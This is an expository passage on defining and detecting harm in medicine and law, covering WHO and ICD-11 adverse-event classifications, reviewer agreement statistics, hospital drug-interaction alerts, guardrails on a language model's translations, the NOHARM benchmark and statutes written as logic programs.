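Other labels depend on what doctors know. WHO's framework calls unexpected harm from a justified treatment an adverse reaction, and a known, unintended effect of a drug's pharmacology a side effect. If a drug unexpectedly lowers white blood cell counts, the first patients affected have an adverse reaction, but once the effect is well known, the same drop in another patient is a side effect.

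An automated reasoner could have found at least one mistake in WHO's framework. The framework lists "reportable circumstance" as a type of incident, giving a badly understaffed intensive care unit as an example, but defines it as a situation in which "no incident occurred". If an editor wrote both statements as axioms, the reasoner would report that the class cannot have any members. A human reader can guess what the drafters meant, but a program that counts incidents would need a rule for whether to include these cases.

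WHO described the framework as "not yet a complete classification", and by 2022 researchers working on its successor were calling it WHO's "former" classification.

### ReMINE: what happened, what people believed and what they recorded

ReMINE was a European Union project to build software for predicting and detecting risks to patients. Its ontology needed a class for adverse events, so the team compared official definitions. According to *Introducing realist ontology for the representation of adverse events* (2008), authoritative sources define the term differently depending on their context. Most of the definitions also require somebody to have observed, assessed, expected or failed to expect something.

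In *An Evolutionary Approach to the Representation of Adverse Events*, Ceusters, Capolupo and colleagues (2009) concluded that "adverse event" does not name a natural kind. They compare it to the class of human beings located in Buffalo. A person is human by nature but can leave Buffalo without changing in any other way. Similarly, two patients can have the same rash after taking the same drug, and only one rash may be an adverse event because only one doctor assessed it as harm.

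ReMINE's own working definition had this problem too. It described an adverse event as a past incident that is documented in a database of adverse events and is an expectation of some preventable future happening. Ceusters and colleagues object that nothing can be both a past event and an expectation, and that, on one reading, entering an incident in the database would make it an adverse event, although nobody can change the past.

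Their remedy is to give separate identifiers to what happened, what someone believed about it and what someone recorded. Their worked example is abstract, so here the treatment is amoxicillin and the patient develops a rash. The identifiers, times and terms in the table are ReMINE's.

| Level | Item | ReMINE's term |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | #2, the patient | Subject of care |
| | #3, giving the amoxicillin, at time t1 | Act of care |
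| | #1, coming out in a rash, at t2 | Process |
| What someone believed | #4, clinician #5's conclusion at t3 that #1 was a harm | Positive harm diagnosis |
| What someone recorded | #6, the clinician's entry at t4 | Adverse event denotator |
| | #7, the database | RAPS repository (RAPS stands for "risks against patient safety") |

The database states that clinician #5 believes #1 was a harm, but not that #1 was a harm, although the clinician could have added that statement too. If a later test shows that a virus caused the rash, the clinician was wrong, but it remains true that the clinician held this belief at t3. A second clinician can record the opposite opinion without making the database inconsistent. Because corrections don't erase earlier judgments, researchers can study who tends to misjudge what.

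In this ontology, an "adverse event" is a process that an entry in the database refers to, while "harm" covers what happened whether or not anyone noticed. The database is faithful to reality only if every adverse event in it is a harm, and complete only if every harm in the hospitals it covers is an adverse event. Engineers would call failures to meet the first standard false alarms and failures to meet the second misses.

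ReMINE defines a harm as a process that expands the range of circumstances in which something would suffer loss or detriment, whether physical, functional, social or economic. This includes the anxious patient, whom the Global Trigger Tool's definition leaves out, but it seems too broad for medicine. Chemotherapy weakens the immune system and so expands the range of circumstances in which a patient would fall ill, even if it cures the cancer. The definition includes no rule for weighing one effect against another, so successful chemotherapy could count as a harm.

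A definition of an adverse event must also fit the ontology's abstract categories. BioPortal's *Adverse Event Reporting Ontology* (2013) first defined an adverse event as a sign that follows the administration of something. In that ontology only processes can follow anything, so every adverse event had to be a process. But a rash was a continuant, a thing that persists through time, so "adverse event rash" was inconsistent.

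### ICD-11: harm, cause and mode

WHO took a more practical approach in ICD-11, its current classification of diseases. *The three-part model for coding causes and mechanisms of healthcare-related adverse events* (Southern, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes how coders record an event in three linked parts. The harm is the injury or illness the patient ends up with. The cause is a drug, procedure, device or other aspect of care. The mode is the way the cause produced the harm, such as an overdose or a device coming loose.

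In one of their examples, a hospital patient with diabetes receives three times the usual dose of a drug and develops dangerously low blood sugar. The coder writes:

`5A21/PL00&XM8S35/PL13.0`

Here `5A21` is low blood sugar in diabetes (the harm), `PL00` is a drug (the cause), and `PL13.0` is an overdose (the mode). Slashes link these parts, and the code after the ampersand specifies that the drug was an antidiabetic.

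This structure lets coders record harm without implying that anyone made a mistake. If a patient hallucinates after taking the correct dose of a malaria drug, the coder assigns a mode code for harm despite correct dosage. *Interpreting and coding causal relationships for quality and safety using ICD-11* (Januel, Southern and Ghali, 2023) describes a patient who has a severe allergic reaction to amoxicillin. The mode is `PL13.6` (known allergen) if the allergy was already known, and `PL13.2` (harm despite correct use) if it was not. The harm and cause codes are the same in both cases, so only the mode shows that the reaction was avoidable.

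Some information about fault still gets lost. In another of Southern and colleagues' examples, a patient falls out of bed and breaks a hip because a nurse forgot to put up the bedrails. The mode is "fall in healthcare". The code doesn't record the forgotten bedrails, so it would be the same if the patient had fallen despite every precaution.

Eastwood, Khair and Southern (2022), in *Decision algorithm for when to use the ICD-11 3-part model*, give three conditions for using the model:

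- The patient experienced an event or developed a condition in the context of healthcare.
- The documentation links it causally to a drug, device, procedure or other aspect of care.
- The patient suffered actual injury or harm.

An irregular heartbeat on the third day after a knee replacement fails the second condition, because the word "after" doesn't show that the surgery caused it. The coder records only the heart condition and its timing. A patient who falls in hospital but is unhurt fails the third condition, and the coder assigns a separate code for a fall without injury. A search for three-part codes would miss both patients, although the surgery may well have caused the irregular heartbeat.

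Coders need medical knowledge to apply the second condition, and cannot rely only on looking for certain words. Januel and colleagues would not link pneumonia to an operation two days earlier, but they would link a haematoma (a collection of blood) to the hip replacement that preceded it, because the clinical context makes that connection obvious.

The third condition also leaves room for judgment. Eastwood and colleagues write that coders record harm when the patient needs an intervention, treatment, a change of treatment, a longer stay or a specialist. Yet in one example that Southern and colleagues reproduce from WHO's guide, a patient shivers violently after a mismatched transfusion and recovers within an hour. The guide codes the shivering as harm, although the description mentions none of those consequences.

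Early tests of the three-part model went well, but Southern and colleagues caution that the tests involved only a few trained coders, who had also helped develop the new codes.

### Do trained reviewers agree?

In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018) had a hospital committee of experienced specialists review the records of 50 deceased patients a second time, without access to its earlier verdicts. The committee found an adverse event in 25 records the first time and 28 the second. It reached the same verdict both times on 41 of the 50 records, or 82 percent.

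Some of this agreement would arise by chance. Two people who flagged 50 and 56 percent of the records at random would agree on half of them. As with the lexicographers' choices of word sense, kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.82-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.64$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance.

Four other studies give comparable figures. In *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently rechecked a small sample of hospital records. *Getting the whole story* measured agreement on the severity of harm in patients' complaints. *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* covers harm from drugs, and *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* covers problems patients described in interviews after going home.

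| Question | Material | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an adverse event? | 50 records of deceased patients | 0.64 |
| Was there an adverse event? | 35 Mexican hospital records | 0.59 |
| What was the outcome due to? | 369 outcomes that patients reported | 0.14 to 0.33 |
| How severe was the harm? | 101 reports in complaints | 0.63 |
| Was it preventable? | 23 events in deceased patients | 0.32 |
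| Was it preventable? | 1,356 drug cases | 0.53 to 0.55 |
| Definitely or only probably preventable? | 869 to 930 drug cases | 0.30 to 0.40 |

Reviewers agree fairly well on whether an adverse event occurred and less well on whether it was preventable. The figure for severity somewhat overstates agreement because it is a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when ratings are close, and because the researchers left out reports with too little information about harm.

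Agreement on severity also requires a shared scale. Cooper and colleagues found 21 scales in research on primary care. Among those designed for primary care, four treated hospital admission as a sign of severe harm and two as a sign of moderate harm. Only six of the 21 covered psychological harm. Cooper and colleagues' own scale includes it but weights duration heavily. They class the anxiety about the antibiotic as moderate harm, but they class the harm as mild in a case where a dying patient went without drugs for three and a half hours while distressed relatives tried to obtain them.

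In Klein and colleagues' study, agreement on preventability depended on whether the same doctor reviewed the record both times. When a different doctor did the second review, kappa was only 0.03, though with so few events the confidence interval reached 0.55. When the same doctor did both reviews, the reported kappa was 0.64, but the reported raw agreement was 57 percent. Kappa cannot exceed raw agreement, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

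Klein and colleagues suspect that reviewers disagree because preventability has no clear, internationally accepted definition. WHO's framework does offer one, "accepted by the community as avoidable in the particular set of circumstances", but this leaves open what the community accepts. The study of drug events suggests that better wording would have a limited effect. Its clinicians used three methods for judging preventability, and the methods nearly always gave the same answer (kappas of 0.88 to 0.99). Most of the disagreement was between clinicians using the same method. Explicit criteria may still have helped, since these clinicians agreed more than Klein's committee did, but the two studies covered very different patients.

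Agreement can rise considerably when reviewers rate cases a second time. In the study of patient-reported outcomes, kappa rose to between 0.62 and 0.76. But higher agreement within a team does not mean that another team would reach the same verdicts. Klein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which discussion within pairs of reviewers barely improved overall reliability, raising kappa from 0.36 to 0.40.

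### Judging a rule or classifier by these labels

Developers usually test a formal rule or a learned classifier against human labels, so disagreement between reviewers limits the score it can get. Suppose two reviewers each find harm in 10 percent of records, close to the 10.3 percent that Mayor and colleagues found in Wales, and their kappa is 0.64. They will then agree on harm in about 6.8 percent of records. A program that copied the first reviewer perfectly would, if judged against the second, appear to miss about a third of the harms, and about a third of the records it flagged would look like false positives. Raw agreement would still be about 94 percent, so reporting only that figure would hide the problem.

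A program that scores much higher than this against a single reviewer may have learned that reviewer's habits. Developers can check by testing it on labels from reviewers whose judgments were not in its training data.

Collecting more labels helps if the disagreements are careless mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not if reviewers have different definitions in mind. If half of them count anxiety as harm and half do not, the majority vote on a record depends on who reviewed it. A classifier trained on the results would learn an unintended mixture of the two definitions.

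ReMINE's separation of beliefs from events would be useful here. If the data record who judged an incident harmful, and under which definition, developers can train and test a classifier on one definition at a time. The classifier then predicts whether reviewers using that definition would call an incident harmful, which is a more modest claim than saying it detects harm. Even unanimous reviewers can miss adverse events. Klein's committee found six on its second reading that it had missed on its first, and it may have missed others both times.

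A constraint layer has to act before the outcome is known, so some of these labels are the wrong target for it. WHO's framework gives a different label to each of the three patients who were connected to the wrong unit of blood. A bedside check could have compared the name on the blood with the patient's name, even though it could not have predicted which label would apply.

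## Drug-safety alerts: hand-written harm rules in daily use

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital prescribing software compares the order with hand-maintained rules about interactions, allergies and doses. If a rule applies, the software shows a warning before anyone knows the outcome. It is a constraint layer, meaning a separate check that can block or flag what a person or a learned model proposes. Here it checks clinicians, and researchers have studied it in daily use for more than two decades.

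### One order, step by step

Suppose a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and a doctor orders the antibiotic Bactrim. The pair is an example in the Leapfrog Group's *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025). (Leapfrog publishes safety ratings of US hospitals.) In outline, the check works like this:

1. The doctor picks Bactrim from a menu, and the software records a code for the product. A drug database links the code to two ingredients, sulfamethoxazole and trimethoprim.
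2. The software pairs the new drug with each drug the patient already takes and looks for a rule about the pair. It finds one: Bactrim can increase the patient's exposure to warfarin, which can cause bleeding.
3. The rule has a severity level. Leapfrog puts this pair at level 2, for combinations with a high potential for harm if the prescriber does nothing about it. Level 1 is for combinations whose risk outweighs their benefit, such as the cholesterol drug simvastatin with the antifungal itraconazole.
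4. The software compares the level with the minimum that the hospital has chosen to display. If the hospital displays only level 1, the doctor gets no warning.
5. Otherwise a warning interrupts the doctor, who can choose another antibiotic, lower the warfarin dose, arrange early blood tests, or override the warning and give a reason.

A few orders should trigger a hard stop, which the doctor cannot override. Leapfrog's examples include an order to inject the cancer drug vincristine into the spinal canal, which has killed patients.

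The editors of the Bactrim rule have already judged the combination dangerous, so the rule doesn't define harm and the software only has to recognise two codes. This makes the check fast and predictable, but dependent on the patient's record. *Evolution of Computerized Provider Order Entry Documentation* (Alanazi and Alruthia, 2026) warns that incomplete patient data can disable such checks. For example, a rule about dose per kilogram cannot run without the patient's weight. A diagnosis code in the wrong part of a hierarchy, like SNOMED CT's code for a heart attack, can also stop a correct rule from applying.

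### How many harmful orders do the rules catch?

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed ten years of results from a test that Leapfrog runs for hospitals. Experts wrote the test's fictitious patients and dangerous orders, basing almost all of them on real incidents in which patients were injured or died. Each hospital enters the patients into its own system as if it had admitted them. A clinician then enters the orders and notes every warning or block. The score is the share of dangerous orders that triggered the right response.

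A hospital could score 100 percent by warning about everything, so the test also includes harmless control orders. Hospitals that report too many warnings on these orders are disqualified, as are those that take longer than six hours. Less than 1 percent of hospitals are disqualified each year for either reason.

The average score rose from 53.9 percent in 2009 to 65.6 percent in 2018, so in 2018 about a third of the dangerous orders went through without the right warning. Hospitals did best on allergies, at 98.4 percent, and worst on drugs that were dangerous given the patient's diagnosis or age, both at 33.2 percent. The national average may have been lower, because the test is voluntary and the hospitals most interested in safety are probably more likely to take it.

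Some of the test orders were based on orders that had killed patients. Bates, Newark and colleagues (2019), in *Ensuring Safe Performance of Electronic Health Records*, expected hospitals to do much better on these, but in 2018 the software warned about only 83 percent of them.

According to TechTarget, 90 percent of hospitals met the Leapfrog Group's standard in 2025, up from 66 percent in 2018. But the pass mark in Leapfrog's *Factsheet* (2026) is 60 percent, so a hospital can pass while its software misses four in ten of the serious errors in the test.

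Most of the missed orders are not due to missing rules. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran the test on a commercial rule set with every alert switched on and compared its scores with those of hospitals that used the same product in 2018.

| Type of check | All alerts on | Hospital average |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age | 100% | 22% |
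| Patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Duplicate treatment | 100% | 75.0% |
| Drug interactions | 100% | 78.0% |
| Daily dose | 100% | 80.4% |
| Allergies | 100% | 96.6% |
| Route (e.g. injection or tablet) | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

Hospitals can raise the minimum severity for interaction warnings, allow doses further above the recommended maximum, and turn off duplicate warnings for whole classes of drugs. The brand of a hospital's record system explained only about 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. In 2024, scores ranged from 26 to 89 percent within one group of 16 hospitals that used the same record system and rule set.

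Some failures are due to missing data. The product has rules about drugs that harm a fetus, but Co and colleagues write that most hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status accurate in patients' records.

Hospitals did better than the product on only one check, the route by which a drug is given. The product's editors had left out some unlikely routes, whereas many hospitals had removed dangerous routes from the ordering menu. If the menu offers vincristine only as an injection or infusion into a vein, nobody can order it into the spine by mistake, and doctors don't have to read a warning.

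The test does not measure harm to patients. The best summary of that evidence here is the meta-analysis *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*. Hospitals with computerised ordering had about half as many preventable adverse drug events as those using paper (risk ratio 0.47, 95 percent confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. Computerised orders are also easier to read than handwriting, so the rules can't account for the whole difference.

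### Why most alerts are false

Hospitals switch off much of the product, even though it could catch 94 percent of the dangerous test orders. They do this mainly because of false alarms, which are hard to avoid when harmful orders are rare.

Suppose that 1 order in 1,000 is harmful, and that a rule catches 95 percent of harmful orders but also flags 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 100,000 orders, 100 are harmful and the rule catches 95 of them. The other 99,900 are safe, and the rule flags 4,995 of these. The share of alerts that are true is therefore

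$$\frac{95}{95+4{,}995}\approx 1.9\%$$

A doctor would see about 53 false alarms for every true one.

Lowering the false-alarm rate would raise the share of true alerts far more than catching more harmful orders would. If the rule caught all 100 harmful orders, still only 2 percent of its alerts would be true. For half the alerts to be true, the rule could flag only about 1 safe order in 1,050, instead of 1 in 20.

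*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports on software that produced 39,286 alerts on 374,133 orders, a rate of 10.5 percent. If only 1 order in 1,000 had been harmful, fewer than 1 percent of those alerts could have been true. Reviewers examined 382 alerts and judged 7.3 percent clinically relevant. That is higher than the calculated share, perhaps because an alert can be relevant without preventing harm. The share for all the alerts is probably higher still, because the researchers deliberately chose 20 types that doctors often overrode.

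### What overrides show

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the average share of alerts that clinicians overrode ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent.

High override rates like these can be appropriate. In the calculation above, a perfect doctor would override every false alarm and no true one, which gives an override rate of 98 percent. A careless doctor who dismissed 98 percent of alerts at random would have the same override rate, but would let through 93 of the 95 harmful orders that the rule caught.

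A doctor can also override an alert while following the rule's advice. Leapfrog's guidance on warfarin and Bactrim is to monitor the patient's blood closely if both drugs are necessary. If a doctor overrides the alert and enters "will monitor", one of the most common reasons in Poly and colleagues' review, they have followed this guidance as long as someone does the monitoring.

The share of overrides judged appropriate is therefore more useful. It ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent across the studies, and from 0 to 95 percent for interaction alerts alone. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97, much higher than is usual for reviewers of adverse events. But each team wrote its own criteria and revised them until its members agreed, so another team might judge the same overrides differently. Some of the range must also reflect real differences between hospitals and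 their rules.

Whether an override is appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In a three-year study at a teaching hospital with nearly 800 beds, reported by Healthcare Dive, 40 percent of overrides were inappropriate. Most overrides of alerts about age and kidney function were inappropriate, while most overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate. Hospitals seem to configure their alerts in nearly the opposite way to what these results suggest, since in the Leapfrog test their systems almost always warn about allergies but rarely about a patient's age.

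Many researchers blame bad overrides on alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant alerts stop paying attention to any of them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding can become a habit, so that clinicians miss the true alerts too. This explanation is plausible, but few researchers have measured the effect directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

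Ray and colleagues point out that users tired of alerts would be expected to override all types at similar rates. If users wrongly override one type but respond well to others, the wording of that type may be the problem, and cutting the total number of alerts might not help. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

### Do the rule sets agree?

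Companies and public bodies maintain competing sets of interaction rules, and these overlap surprisingly little.

| Interactions compared | Sources | Total found | In every source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinners taken by mouth | 3 | 2,496 | 13.2% |
| Drugs of patients with multiple sclerosis | 3 | 1,684 | 18.9% |
| Herbal medicines with drugs | 4 | 120 | 1.7% |

The first row comes from *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants*, which also found that 63.8 percent of the interactions appeared in only one source. The third row comes from *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*.

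*Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, the source of the second row, also compared severity ratings. The Stockley's database rated 37.4 percent of its interactions as severe, while the MediQ database rated only 0.9 percent of its own as severe. Stockley's gave its top rating to 110 interactions that MediQ rated mild. A hospital that displayed only severe interactions would give its doctors very different warnings depending on which database it had bought.

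Agreement may be better on the most dangerous combinations. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* found that the two public sources each shared less than 30 percent of their interactions with the other. But Multum, a commercial source, contained 91 percent of a reference list of high-severity interactions and rated nearly all of these as major. This is one product and one list from 2015 or earlier, so it does not outweigh the disagreement over severity, but it suggests that much of the low overlap concerns interactions that few people would want a warning about.

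This can happen even if every statement in the databases is true. Two drugs may interact measurably in the body without ever harming a patient, so editors have to decide how much evidence and how much risk justify a rule. Rating severity raises the same problem as choosing a baseline in definitions of harm. An editor could rate what happens if nobody acts on the warning or if the doctor monitors the patient, and the two ratings may differ widely.

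### What trimming achieved

If people ignore most alerts, a smaller rule set can prevent more harm than a larger one. The rule in the earlier calculation flags 95 harmful orders. If doctors heed 10 percent of those alerts, they stop 9 or 10 of the orders. A trimmed rule might flag only 60 harmful orders but 0.5 percent of safe orders instead of 5 percent, so about 11 percent of its alerts would be true. If doctors then heeded half the true alerts, they would stop 30 harmful orders. These numbers are invented, and the argument depends on doctors paying more attention when there are fewer alerts.

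A randomised trial with 9,887 patients in nine Dutch intensive care units tested software that warned only of drug interactions considered high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to this software at randomly assigned times. Patients then received 12 percent fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 doses, after adjustment (95 percent confidence interval 5 to 18 percent). According to Medical Xpress (2024), the researchers published one list of combinations that should trigger alerts in intensive care and another of those that need none, so that other hospitals would not have to repeat the work.

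The 12 percent is good evidence for a short, relevant list of alerts, but it reflects more than the effect of removing alerts. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial, so the researchers added alerts in the other four. The trial also counted risky combinations, not injuries.

*A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* describes earlier attempts by other teams that went much further, including a minimum list of 15 high-severity interactions. A list this short would produce few false alarms, but it would leave every other interaction unchecked.

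Hospitals have also removed some bad alerts without losing good ones. The Leapfrog test includes nuisance orders, which are combinations once thought dangerous but since found to be safe. Bates and colleagues report that correct handling of these orders rose from 65.7 percent in 2014 to 89.7 percent in 2018, while the average score on dangerous orders rose from 58.7 to 65.6 percent. There is still some trade-off, since hospitals that wrongly warned about more than one nuisance order scored about 3 points higher on dangerous orders.

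Another option is to keep the rules but let only the most serious ones block an order. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a prescription at a specialty hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.91% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 0.99% |

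The reminders had almost no effect, though they made up 42 percent of all alerts. Pharmacists reserve the higher alert levels for more serious problems, which explains part of the difference between the levels. Even so, a rule that produces only a reminder has very little effect, although it adds to the system's nominal coverage.

### Checking drug names in a model's output

Similar rules can check what a language model writes. Drug companies must process reports of suspected side effects from many countries, and a translation that names the wrong drug could hide a real danger or suggest a false one. Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, trained a small language model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives, then added an explicit check on its output.

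The check looks for drug names in both the Japanese report and the English narrative, using a drug dictionary that matches brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in one text but not the other, the software sends the case for correction. The check does the same for side effects using MedDRA, a standard vocabulary with about 28,000 preferred terms.

Experts who reviewed 210 of the model's translations found errors with drug names in 59 percent and with side effects in 66 percent. In a random sample of 20 cases, the check caught every drug name that the model had invented. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the model was far weaker than current ones.

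The check missed some misspelled drug names when the model had spelled the same name correctly in another sentence, because the correct spelling matched the Japanese text and the misspelling matched nothing in the dictionary. The check on side effects was much less useful. It reported many unmatched terms even in the human translations, possibly because the names of side effects contain so many ordinary words.

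Comparing names also can't show whether the model has linked them correctly. Suppose a patient took a blood-pressure drug and an antibiotic, and the report attributes a rash to the antibiotic. If the translation attributes it to the blood-pressure drug, both texts still name both drugs and the rash, so the translation passes the check despite a dangerous error. The experts also found wrong dates and missing information about causes, which comparing drug names cannot detect.

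Hakim and colleagues also tried a learned signal, the model's own uncertainty about each word, but the more accurate translations tended to have higher, not lower, uncertainty. The explicit check was narrower but worked as intended on invented names.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written medical advice. Physicians listed a total of 4,249 actions that a doctor might plausibly take in these cases. Specialists rated each action by weighing its benefits against its harms, using WHO's definitions of severity. A model loses marks for recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one.

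Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and 4 clinical tools that look up medical sources. The advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37 percent. An assistant that recommended nothing would therefore pass every check for harmful recommendations, even though it would be more dangerous than any system tested.

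At these rates, false alarms are less of a problem than for ordinary prescriptions. If a check caught 95 percent of the best system's severe cases and flagged 5 percent of its other cases, about 36 percent of the alerts would be true, compared with 2 percent in the earlier calculation. But more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test or treatment the patient needed. A check that looks only for harmful recommendations could therefore catch at most a fifth of the severe errors.

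Rules can detect an omission if something in the order triggers them. For example, when a doctor orders warfarin, prescribing software can prompt them to order the blood tests that should go with it. Hospitals also do poorly on these prompts, averaging 32.6 percent in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023). But if a model misses the possibility of cancer, it recommends nothing that could trigger a rule about cancer.

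Having a person check the advice helps only partly. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study with 101 physicians, who did better with AI assistance than with conventional resources. But they often left out the AI's valuable recommendations, and they scored below many of the AI systems working alone.

The NOHARM test can detect omissions because physicians wrote down what each patient needed. This took 12,747 expert ratings for 100 cases, and the ratings do not apply to new patients. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) replaces the physicians with a jury of language models that apply written principles about harm. The jury can grade far more answers, but the judgment of what counts as harmful then comes from learned models again.

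## Legal ontologies and statutes written as code

Hospitals had to write their own rules about dangerous prescriptions, but legislatures have written rules about harm for centuries. A statute already sets out conditions, exceptions and many definitions, so it seems a programmer only needs to translate it into code. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) tried this with a 1981 Act that defines who is a British citizen.

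### One clause as a rule

Under section 1(1), a person born in the UK after the Act took effect is a citizen if either parent was then a citizen or settled in the UK. In the notation of Prolog, the programming language they used, a simplified version looks like this:

```
citizen(X) :- born_in_uk(X), born_on(X, Date),
              Date >= 1_Jan_1983,
              parent(P, X), qualifies(P, Date).
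qualifies(P, Date) :- citizen_on(P, Date).
qualifies(P, Date) :- settled_in_uk_on(P, Date).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and the commas mean "and". The program works backwards from the conclusion. To show that Peter is a citizen, it must establish each condition from another rule, a stored fact, a calculation or an answer from the user. In a sample consultation, the user enters that Peter was born in the UK on 3 May 1983 and that William is his father. The program then prompts for William's status under earlier laws and concludes that Peter is a citizen. The user can type "why" to see the reason for a question and "how" to see the steps behind an answer.

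Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into about 500 rules in two months, without expert legal help. Many of the rules needed rewriting as later sections were added. For example, section 1(3) applies only to people who are not citizens under the first two subsections, so each conclusion had to record the section it came from.

The Act also does not define some vague terms, such as "good character". The program assumes that these conditions hold and gives a qualified answer, such as that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, describes this as bracketing the vague concept and letting the user confirm it. Sergot and colleagues also left out the Act's offences and most decisions at the Secretary of State's discretion.

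This works well for nationality because most cases depend on dates, places and parentage, and the vague terms appear only at the lowest level of detail. In a law against causing harm, the vague term is often the main condition.

Counterfactuals were another difficulty, since some provisions cover a person who would have become a citizen but for having died. Sergot and colleagues wrote a second set of rules for people who had died but met every other condition. This was tedious but possible, because the drafters probably meant only for readers to change one fact and apply the rest of the Act. There is no such statutory shortcut for working out how a patient would have fared without treatment.

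### Rules that exceptions can defeat

Legal drafters often state a general rule and list its exceptions separately. Lawyers and logicians call such a rule defeasible, and it behaves like Cyc's default rules. The EU's AI Act has an example with two layers. Organisations and people who use AI systems have certain duties, people who use them for purely personal purposes are exempt, and criminal activity never counts as purely personal. As defeasible rules:

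```
r1: uses an AI system     => has a user's duties
r2: purely personal use   => does not have them
r3: criminal activity     => has them
r2 overrides r1;  r3 overrides r2
```

Someone who clones a neighbour's voice at home to defraud the neighbour's parents seems to fall under all three rules. The third overrides the second, so the duties apply.

Sergot and colleagues handled exceptions with negation as failure, which means that if the program cannot show that an exception applies, it proceeds as if none does. This is safe if the statute lists every exception, but they warn that finding every legal provision that might affect a case is notoriously difficult.

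Under section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act, a newborn found abandoned in the UK counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If the parents later turn up and neither qualified, the program withdraws its conclusion that the child is a citizen. Sergot and colleagues found no provision for this situation in the Act and suspected that the drafters had not foreseen it. Writing a law as code can therefore expose gaps in the law.

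### Vehicles in the park

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1958 why even carefully drafted rules leave some gaps. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this uncertainty "open texture".

Open texture is a different problem from defeasibility. Under H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park, an ambulance is clearly a vehicle, so the rule needs an exception for it. With roller skates, it is unclear whether the rule applies at all. Lon Fuller, who disagreed with Hart about how judges interpret rules, gave the harder case of a working military truck that veterans want to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but a drafter would be unlikely to think of listing it as an exception.

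If the park's managers defined a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor, a program could apply the definition, but it would ban electric wheelchairs and admit a horse-drawn cart. More fundamentally, Hart argued that legislators are unsure of their aims as well as of future facts. Until a child brings a motorised toy car, nobody may have decided how much quiet to give up for the child's enjoyment, in which case an engineer cannot get that decision from the drafters.

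### What legal ontologies represent

LKIF Core is an ontology of basic legal concepts that Hoekstra, Breuker, Di Bello and Boer published in 2007 as part of a European research project. It is written in OWL and has classes for actions, roles, beliefs, documents and norms. A norm, such as an obligation, permission or prohibition, allows or disallows some situation. Roles let the same person be a buyer in one transaction and a witness in another.

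LegalRuleML, a standard from the industry body OASIS, is a format for writing the rules themselves. An author can mark a rule as an obligation, name who bears it, link it to the passage of law it comes from, and state which rules override it. The format can also store rival interpretations of the same passage.

Neither LKIF Core nor LegalRuleML defines harm. LKIF Core has no class for harm or damage, so anyone modelling injury law has to add one. LegalRuleML can connect a violation to a penalty or to whatever the violator must do to repair it, but the size of the loss has to come from elsewhere.

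Evidence on their coverage comes mainly from research projects. LKIF Core's developers tried it on an EU directive on driving licences. Robaldo, Bartolini and Lenzini (2020) used LegalRuleML to encode the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, in 966 formulas. This shows that the format can handle a long and complicated law, but encoding a condition doesn't always let a program check it. Under the GDPR, for instance, an organisation must report a data breach within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. Someone has to assess that risk, even though a program can count the hours.

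### Why tax law is easier

Programmers have gone further with tax and benefit law, turning it into software that people use. Catala, a programming language that Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced in 2021, keeps the law's structure of general rules and exceptions. The programmer puts each piece of code next to the passage of law it implements, so a lawyer can check the two together. When Catala's designers encoded French family benefits, they found a bug in the government's software.

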